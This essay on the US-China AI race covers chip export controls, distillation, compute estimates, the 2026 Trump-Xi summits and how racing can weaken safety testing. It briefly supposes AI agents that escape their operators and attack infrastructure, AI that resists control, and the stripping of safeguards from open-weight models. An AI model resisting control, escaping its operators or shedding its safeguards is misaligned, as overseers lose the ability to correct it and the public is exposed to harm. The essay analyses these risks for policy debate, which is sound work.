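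Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the researchers checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it was right every time. The match identifies the chips that generated the starting numbers, which makes it likely, though not certain, that Blackwell chips were also used for the training. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* notes that the match cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

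Distillation gives a follower some of the results of experiments it never ran. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do this systematically, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. All three companies lose business to cheaper copies, but an unnamed former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic also called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories from building their own data pipelines. It is much harder to say how many months distillation takes off the lead. Distillation takes compute, so tighter chip controls should hinder it somewhat.

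Companies also give away some abilities on purpose by publishing their models' weights. A Chinese laboratory can download an American model released this way without needing to distill it. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, which limits what Chinese laboratories can get this way. Chinese open-weight releases weaken the protection that a lead offers against misuse. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability and remove its safeguards, it no longer helps for an American company to guard the same ability carefully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That gap may grow, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

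### Anthropic's two scenarios and their figures

In the first scenario of Anthropic's *2028*, Washington closes these leaks. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China reaches the 2028 American level only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves the leaks open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China meets its own demand with American chips it buys, smuggles or rents, which frees its older chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba then build data centres across poorer countries to run cheap models that are good enough for most customers.

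The second scenario is close to the present. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese models trail "by several months or more". That is in line with Anthropic's estimate and with Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Such estimates compare released models, so they miss any that a laboratory is using only internally. If seven months is about right, closing the leaks would have to roughly double or triple the lead to produce Anthropic's first scenario.

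Anthropic's figures for Huawei's total computing output, 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, come from McGuire's high case. That case assumes Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its output is under 3 percent of Nvidia's, falling to 1 percent by 2027. Anthropic used the high case, although the median case would have supported its argument better.

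But these percentages cover only what two companies make. They leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. They also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to American compute.

Anthropic's other figure, that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, covers more of this. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" and says it holds only if the United States strengthens its restrictions. Other estimates come from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* and IFP, a think tank that favors chip controls. They differ mainly because they count different things. McGuire says the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so each ratio can be roughly converted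 into months.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times | 25 to 33 |
| Anthropic | Access to compute if the US tightens controls | About 11 times | 20 |
| Astral Codex Ten | All compute, before the US approved sales of the H200 chip | 10 times | 19 |
| AI Futures Project | Shares of world compute (China about 15 percent) | About 5 times | 13 |
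| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025, whatever their quality | About 3 times | 9 |

The conversion assumes that each side's largest training run is proportional to its total compute, and it ignores copying. Under those assumptions, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a reasonable guess at the lead a tenfold compute advantage would bring if nothing leaked. The measured gap of about seven months is smaller than nearly every ratio in the table implies. Distillation, shared research and the pooling of chips for flagship models could each explain part of the difference, and a government could prevent only some of these. For example, research that Americans publish openly will reach China regardless of any limits on chips.

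The totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten, because outsiders don't know how much compute China rents or smuggles. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Anthropic about the trend. It thinks sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, but expects China's share to stay about the same through 2027, even allowing for smuggling and growing Chinese production. In that case the controls would preserve the present gap without widening it much.

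### What the United States allows

American policy in late 2026 is strict about the newest chips and more permissive about older ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. This Hopper chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell them. A rule that took effect in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It limits shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and requires independent testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

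IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make itself that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exports at the limit would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from AMD, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

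Far fewer seem to have reached mainland China. Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Treasury Secretary Bessent says no further limits on older chips are needed. China's shortage of legal American chips therefore depends partly on decisions that Beijing could reverse.

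The administration has restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute. Since November 19, a rule has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H200s deliver. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't give enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

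This addresses one of the largest leaks that Anthropic described in May, but its effect depends on enforcement. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says officials will review applications case by case, so they can still approve exports. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the rule targets data centres in third countries. Because the rule licenses exports, it does not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. Chipmaking equipment is another weak point. Feith told the Senate in June that Dutch and Japanese companies were still selling China tools, parts and repairs, and that American companies were supplying equipment from offshore.

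### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the safety argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into a year or less, and he thought AI would be hardest to control during that period. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could slow down then and put more work into safety, while a country with a two-month lead would have no margin to do so.

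Anthropic's version is less specific. Anthropic says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI, and that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. Its first scenario doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei's later proposal for pacing is closer to what Aschenbrenner described, because he would have democracies slow down as far as their lead allows.

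How much time a lead buys for safety depends on how quickly the follower copies. Published estimates of the gap usually look backwards, so a gap of 12 months means that a year ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one. The follower may need less than 12 months to catch up, because reproducing a result is often easier than discovering it. Suppose the leader stops for four months to work on safety and the follower carries on. The table gives the follower's speed as the number of months of the leader's past progress that the follower covers in one month.

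| Follower's speed | Leader's progress still to cover after the delay | Time the follower needs to cover it | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9 months | 12 months | Never, and the gap grows again |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | Never |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months | Month 16 instead of month 24 |
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months | Month 8 instead of month 12 |

At 1.5 times the leader's speed, the follower makes six months of progress during the four-month delay. It could match the leader's present model in another four months. Once the leader starts again, the gap keeps closing by half a month every month, so the delay lets the follower catch up eight months sooner. With today's gap of about seven months, the follower would be only about one month behind when the delay ended.

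If controls hold the follower's speed below 1, as in the top row, the leader can stop, work on safety and then rebuild its lead. This is the best reason to think chip controls could help with safety. It also means that how fast China catches up matters more than how many months behind it is today.

In practice, a follower's speed will vary. One that relies on distillation will slow down once it has nothing better to copy, but recursive self-improvement could speed a follower up. If the follower, like the leader, has automated its research by then, it could make far more progress in four months than it could today. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead during this same period, so a lead that looks comfortable now may leave less time for safety work when that work needs it most.

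### The cost of the safety rules under discussion

Most safety rules would not require a four-month stop. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supports the AI safety movement, estimated the cost of the main American proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

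He estimated that two non-profits that already test models for dangerous abilities have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. On that basis, he allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be about 0.1 percent of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

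At the growth rate that McGuire gives, losing 2 percent of compute sets a laboratory back by about five days. Alexander might be wrong about the cost of training, but his conclusion would hold even if the rules took up 10 percent of compute, because the setback would still be less than a month. His assumption of a tenfold advantage hardly matters here either, because a 2 percent loss would cause the same delay if the advantage were fivefold.

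Alexander's estimate is weakest on delay, because he counts delay as part of the cost of training. A company can pay for more staff and chips, but it cannot recover a month spent waiting for test results. A law that held back each model for a month would be about as large a setback as losing 11 percent of compute, and a four-month stop about as large as losing 38 percent. His 1 to 2 percent therefore applies to rules about disclosure and testing that run alongside development, but not to pacing, or to compulsory approval before release if the approval is slow. He accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially.

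He also compared safety rules with chip sales. Drawing on IFP's work, he calculated that large sales of advanced chips could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that is a loss of more than a year. On these numbers, anyone who opposes testing rules because of China should worry far more about chips, yet he found that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, wanted looser export policy. Some safety rules might also protect the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better security keeps out Chinese spies as well as criminals.

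### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics think export controls will make America lose its lead in the long run. Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* reports that Huawei executives openly credit American policy with their company's move into chips. Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now design software, networks and models for Chinese hardware. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar argument and recommends selling chips to China so that America remains the main supplier. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a national effort to end China's dependence on Western chips and considers this effort more important than smuggling.

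Supporters of controls answer that China wanted independence anyway. Feith points out that it came to dominate solar power, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it, and Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the restrictions. When Washington offered the H200, a better chip than Huawei could make, Beijing limited imports to protect its own industry. More sales therefore seem unlikely to have kept China dependent, although Beijing might have welcomed the chips more readily before the controls led it to expect a cut-off.

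The case for restricting chipmaking equipment is stronger than the case for restricting every advanced chip. If America withholds finished chips, Chinese customers have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Withholding chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips if it had been free to buy EUV machines. Even ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes sweeping chip bans, wants to keep the controls on equipment.

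Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and military power by 2028. If that is right, controls that work for five years would last long enough, even if China ends up with a stronger chip industry. But if the decisive advances come in 2040, America may have given up its influence over Chinese hardware for a lead that ended before those advances arrived.

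### Competition among American companies

The United States as a whole may lead China, but each company decides when to train its next model. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of another, with China 12 months behind. If the first company stops for four months, its American competitor overtakes it and ends up two months ahead. The United States still has most of its lead over China, but the most advanced models keep improving and only one company has done the extra safety work. That company has also lost customers and investors by waiting, so it has less reason to wait next time.

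If a Chinese rival a few months behind puts pressure on American companies to skip safety work, as Anthropic argues, then so does an American rival a few weeks behind. A longer lead over China would not remove the pressure from American rivals, but it could make a national rule easier to pass, because politicians could no longer say that any delay would let China win. Congress would still have to pass the rule, or the companies would have to agree on a delay among themselves, which could break antitrust law without a waiver.

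American companies could already afford a short joint delay on most estimates of the gap, but the administration opposes a slowdown.

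## Why agreement is not made a condition of leading

Many people who think American companies have time for a short delay still believe democracies should not wait for an international agreement before going further. Amodei, for example, would slow down only as much as is possible without losing the lead, which leaves the decision with democracies rather than Beijing.

Imagine a strict rule under which democracies may train more capable models only once their rivals have signed a safety agreement. Supporters of the leadership-first view find three faults with it:

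- **Refusal.** A rival can stop democracies from advancing simply by not signing. Refusing costs it nothing, because the rule binds only the other side, and it can use the time to catch up.
- **Delay.** Diplomats often need years to reach an agreement, while AI companies release stronger models every few months.
- **Cheating.** If one side complies while the other trains in secret, the side that complied bears the loss.

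The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing show how slow diplomacy can be. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September they agreed to set up the incident channel, but on November 19 the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that the two sides still had to settle the details. After six months they had only a plan for a hotline, and Sacks's lower estimate of the American lead is six months.

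How much a democracy would lose if the other side cheated depends on how soon it found out. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to stop training for a year. If China secretly kept training at America's usual speed, it would catch up after seven months and finish the year five months ahead. If inspectors discovered the training after three months, the United States could start again with four months of its lead left. A longer lead makes an agreement safer for the leader to sign because there is more time to catch cheating. The follower has no such margin and would only fall further behind if the leader cheated.

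### Four claims that sound alike

People draw several conclusions from these faults and often treat them as one:

1. Democracies should not stop alone.
2. No rival should hold a veto over what democracies build.
3. A lead makes a good agreement more likely.
4. A lead should take priority over an agreement when the two conflict.

Only the last claim is the leadership-first view, and comparing three outcomes shows why it needs its own argument. In a *race*, there is no agreement and democracies keep their lead. In a *deal*, both sides accept a limit and democracies lose their lead. In a *lone stop*, only democracies stop and the rival overtakes them.

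| View | Best | Middle | Worst | Choice if the rival refuses to sign | Choice if the rival offers a deal that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership-first | Race | Deal | Lone stop | Race | Race |
| Coordination-first | Deal | Race | Lone stop | Race | Deal |

Supporters of both views would keep training if the rival refused to stop, so arguments against stopping alone or giving the rival a veto cannot settle their disagreement. A politician who says that China would never stop has explained why a deal is unavailable, but not whether democracies should accept one if it became available.

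Some people would dispute even the ranking of stopping alone as the worst option. If the next models are likely to escape human control whoever builds them, a lead over a rival is worth little, and stopping alone at least removes one of the builders. Most people who want an agreement don't go that far, but the case against stopping alone therefore assumes that the leader can probably control what it builds.

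The risk of cheating offers a better route to the leadership-first view, because a deal that the rival secretly breaks turns into a lone stop. Let *D*, *R* and *S* be the values of a deal that both sides keep, a race and a lone stop, and let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats and nobody finds out in time. Signing is then worth (1 − *q*)*D* + *qS*, which is more than racing is worth when

*q* < (*D* − *R*) / (*D* − *S*).

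If a deal is worth 10, a race 6 and stopping alone 0, democracies should sign as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below 40 percent. Someone who thinks racing is very dangerous might value it at only 2, which raises the threshold to 80 percent. The threshold falls to about 14 percent for someone who thinks a deal is barely better than racing, at 7 against 6. These numbers are invented, but any argument from cheating needs estimates of how often cheating would succeed and how much safer a deal would be than a race, and most people who say China would cheat provide neither.

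The claim that a lead makes agreement more likely, if true, gives supporters of the coordination-first view a reason to build a lead now and trade it away later. It offers much less support for the leadership-first view, because supporters of that view would not make the trade.

### Stopping only if the other side stops

Most advocates of an agreement propose a halt that both sides join. The 2023 pause letter asked for a pause that was verifiable and included "all key actors", though critics often describe it as a call for the West to disarm. Few people therefore defend a rule that would give a rival a veto.

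Under a conditional pledge, a government announces that it will stop if its rival stops, and that otherwise it will carry on. This avoids the veto because a rival that refuses can block a joint halt but cannot stop the other side's work. Slow talks also no longer make democracies lose their lead, since training continues during the negotiations. Delay may still reduce safety, if dangerous models arrive before the agreement does.

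Nuclear testing provides both a discouraging and an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of explosions it had prepared during the halt. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the three governments had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

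Kennedy could make that offer at little risk because American instruments could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the treaty left them out. Training a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre is more like an underground test, so a conditional pledge on AI would need a way to check that the other side had stopped.

The number of countries that must agree also matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries that together produced 55 percent of emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. A pledge on frontier AI could likewise take effect once the countries with nearly all of the world's advanced chips had joined. China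 could still block the pledge by refusing to join, but a country with few chips could not.

Conditional pledges also have weaknesses. Each side may wait for the other to move first, and a government's promise means little unless it can stop its own companies. The hardest problem is agreeing where to stop. The leader can offer to freeze everyone at present levels, which would keep it seven months ahead while the freeze lasted, and the follower can offer to stop once it has caught up. Each can make its offer expecting the other to refuse, then blame the other for the race.

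### Whether a lead helps in negotiations

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he did not believe the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that the United States would build its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

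Chinese commentators tell the same story with the roles reversed. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) described their view that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Each account makes its own side look stronger, and the fact that the talks took place doesn't support either over the other.

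There are still good reasons to think that strength helps, because the stronger party has more to offer and more to withhold. The United States can sell chips or refuse them, open its cloud services to Chinese companies or close them, and share what its laboratories know about testing dangerous models. In May CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to forestall new export controls and buy time. Beijing seemed just as concerned in November, after Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that stopping the spiral of new controls was very important for China. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power.

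But getting a rival's attention is easier than getting it to accept a limit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules. China also has leverage, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, was due to expire later in November. The American offer of chips has also lost some of its value. Bessent himself has spoken of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, as China tries to build its own supply.

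A follower may also refuse any agreement that makes its inferiority permanent. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were operating, so the Soviet Union would have had to abandon its programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union demanded that the American bombs be eliminated first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Even a monopoly, the largest lead a country can have, did not bring an agreement. The two governments first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

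Followers have sometimes accepted less than equality when they got something in return. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The arrangement held for more than a decade before Japan withdrew. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. These cases are too few to show how often such bargains succeed, but they suggest that the leader has to offer something in return. A country that says it will never loosen its chip controls has ruled out one of the few concessions that China has openly asked for.

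A bigger lead makes a leader's terms harder to refuse, but it may also make the leader less willing to negotiate, because it has more to lose by agreeing to a shared limit. Bessent suggested that China would see no reason to talk if it were ahead, and the same might be true of the United States. Trump's statements give some support to this. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, The Straits Times reported, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

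How countries expect the lead to change may matter more than its size today. A country that expects to be further ahead in two years will prefer to negotiate then, as will a rival that expects to have caught up. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators mostly believe further controls will push their companies toward self-sufficiency. Both governments can therefore expect their relative position to improve if they wait, although at least one of them must be wrong.

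Supporters of the leadership-first view can justify postponing an agreement until America's lead is larger only if that lead will grow. If leaks and Chinese chipmaking are eroding it, as Anthropic fears, then America should already be negotiating hard, because its bargaining position is as good now as it will ever be.

### Bletchley and Paris

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union warned in a joint declaration there that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not agree to limit anything.

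In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, about 60 signatories including China, France and India endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

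In Paris, the leading country refused to sign the statement and China, its main rival, signed. The statement contained no real limits, so signing it required no country to give anything up and doesn't show that China is more willing than the leader to accept such limits. For the same reason, the refusals had no effect on how fast anyone trained models, so Paris did not test the argument about a veto.

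The two summits are more useful as evidence about leverage. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023. The average may hide some movement, but there is no sign of a change in the lead large enough to explain why the United States signed in 2023, refused in 2025 and opened talks with Beijing in 2026. A new president took office between the signing and the refusal. By the time the talks opened, American companies had built models such as Claude Mythos Preview whose hacking abilities alarmed the Treasury, which had begun working with the largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their systems. Politics and fear of the technology seem to have mattered more than a few months of lead.

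### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks of September 2026 were the governments' first official dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office.

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 summits comes from each government's separate statements, which do not fully match. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adopted Xi's phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". It also reported agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, as Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) pointed out. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted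 by Stanford's DigiChina project described the new channels for dialogue as an uncertain promise.

The September accounts are closer to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House also claimed that both sides would now use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced the same dialogue and channel but still called the technology artificial intelligence. The name would matter in a treaty, because an agreement on superintelligence in the usual sense would cover machines that nobody has built yet, while an agreement on AI would also cover models already on sale.

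Neither Washington nor Beijing explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trade officials had done much of the preparation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations.

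On November 10 Bessent set out the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and should show how nations can reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", but he did not suggest that either country should slow down. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the work had begun at Trump's direction.

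*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. So the meeting the leaders had promised for November took place, at least as a summit. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a separate working session of the AI dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

President Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what this meant, according to the financial news site BigGo in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent went further the next day and announced the agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The agreement, if Beijing confirms it, will extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to warfare in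 general.

The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's statement of what both countries should do.

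| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Strategic stability, with agreements on Iran and North Korea | Strategic stability, without confirming those agreements |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An artificial intelligence dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined, and humans involved in major military action | A call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

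TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on an AI's advice would be "involved" in a loose sense.

These results are modest but useful. If an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control attacks a Chinese power station, an American official who can call Beijing and explain may prevent a war. A hotline can also help officials get to know each other before they attempt anything more ambitious. Bessent can fairly say that the two governments reached these understandings while competing as hard as before, so competition does not rule out all cooperation.

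The understandings cannot show that leading should come before agreeing, however, because none of them would reduce the United States' lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required care, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Neither man has said publicly what China would have to offer before the United States gave up part of its lead, or whether any offer would be enough.

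### What China asks for

Xi has proposed global rules on AI since October 2023, when he launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for AI to remain under human control and says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the cooperation organization that Shanghai now hosts.

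In his July 2026 speech, Xi put similar weight on development. He said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance, and that unequal access to it could create "new historical injustices". He offered to help poorer countries build their own AI abilities. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which would give members an alternative to expensive or closed Western systems. These proposals would help poorer countries and also bring Chinese companies users and influence.

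Chinese scholars who commented on the summits mostly wanted the two governments to carry out what they had already agreed. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) after the May meeting described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising and credited the leaders with moving the subject into a more pragmatic framework. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan's institute of international studies, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more critical, saying that the new American rules on remote access to chips had added to the friction and that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Scholars quoted in state media are unlikely to contradict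 their government, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants Americans to hear than of what it would accept in private.

On this evidence, Beijing wants to be consulted about safety, to have a say in writing the rules, and to be free to catch up. An agreement that kept American chip controls and froze both countries at their present level would deny it the freedom to catch up. The United States would find it as hard to accept a deal that lifted the controls and capped both countries at the same level, because that would end its lead. A compromise might give China a limited supply of chips in exchange for AI limits that both sides could check. Neither government has publicly proposed one. The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on January 10.

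## How a race can weaken safety

While the United States and China put off any agreement that would limit either of them, their companies keep competing. Many supporters of the coordination-first view consider this competition one of the main dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as developing AI mainly to get there first. A country that races in this sense avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. Most competition is milder, so the harm depends on how far companies and governments put speed ahead of everything else.

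### Less time and less effort for safety

A laboratory needs time to find out what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They will have learned less by the time models reach any given level of capability, even if nobody cancels any tests.

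Anthropic (2026) described safety testing falling behind model progress when it announced a new version of its safety policy. It could no longer use quick tests to show that its models lacked the knowledge to help with biological weapons, so it supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Fast progress would cause this problem even without competition.

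Competition can also make test results less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the highest level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests show the developer when its models are about to exceed that level. It then has to stop until safety research has raised the level. If competition makes stopping impossible, the test results are of little use. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, so a race would reduce the value of work meant to make the race safe.

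Safety research also needs staff and chips, and a company that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to use both to build a stronger model instead. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that the company never kept the promise. Pressure from rivals could explain that, but so could a change of mind about the research or a wish to serve more customers.

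Speed does benefit safety research, because researchers can learn things from powerful models that they could not learn from weak ones, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. Amodei made a similar point when he said that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that slower development could also slow this research, but reply that many dangers are not technical. A perfectly obedient AI could still help a small group seize power. Competing companies and governments could also hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people had little say left. Laws and institutions protect against such dangers, and they take years to build however good the models are. This reply works well for misuse and gradual loss of power, but less well for AI that resists control, where having better models to study might justify some extra speed.

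### Secrecy and reluctant governments

A laboratory that discovers a better training method has a reason to hide it, and a state that believes its survival is at stake has a stronger reason. Secrecy helps safety by making dangerous models harder to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking developers' claims and laboratories from learning from one another's accidents. Voters and legislators cannot have much of a debate about AI if they don't know what developers are building.

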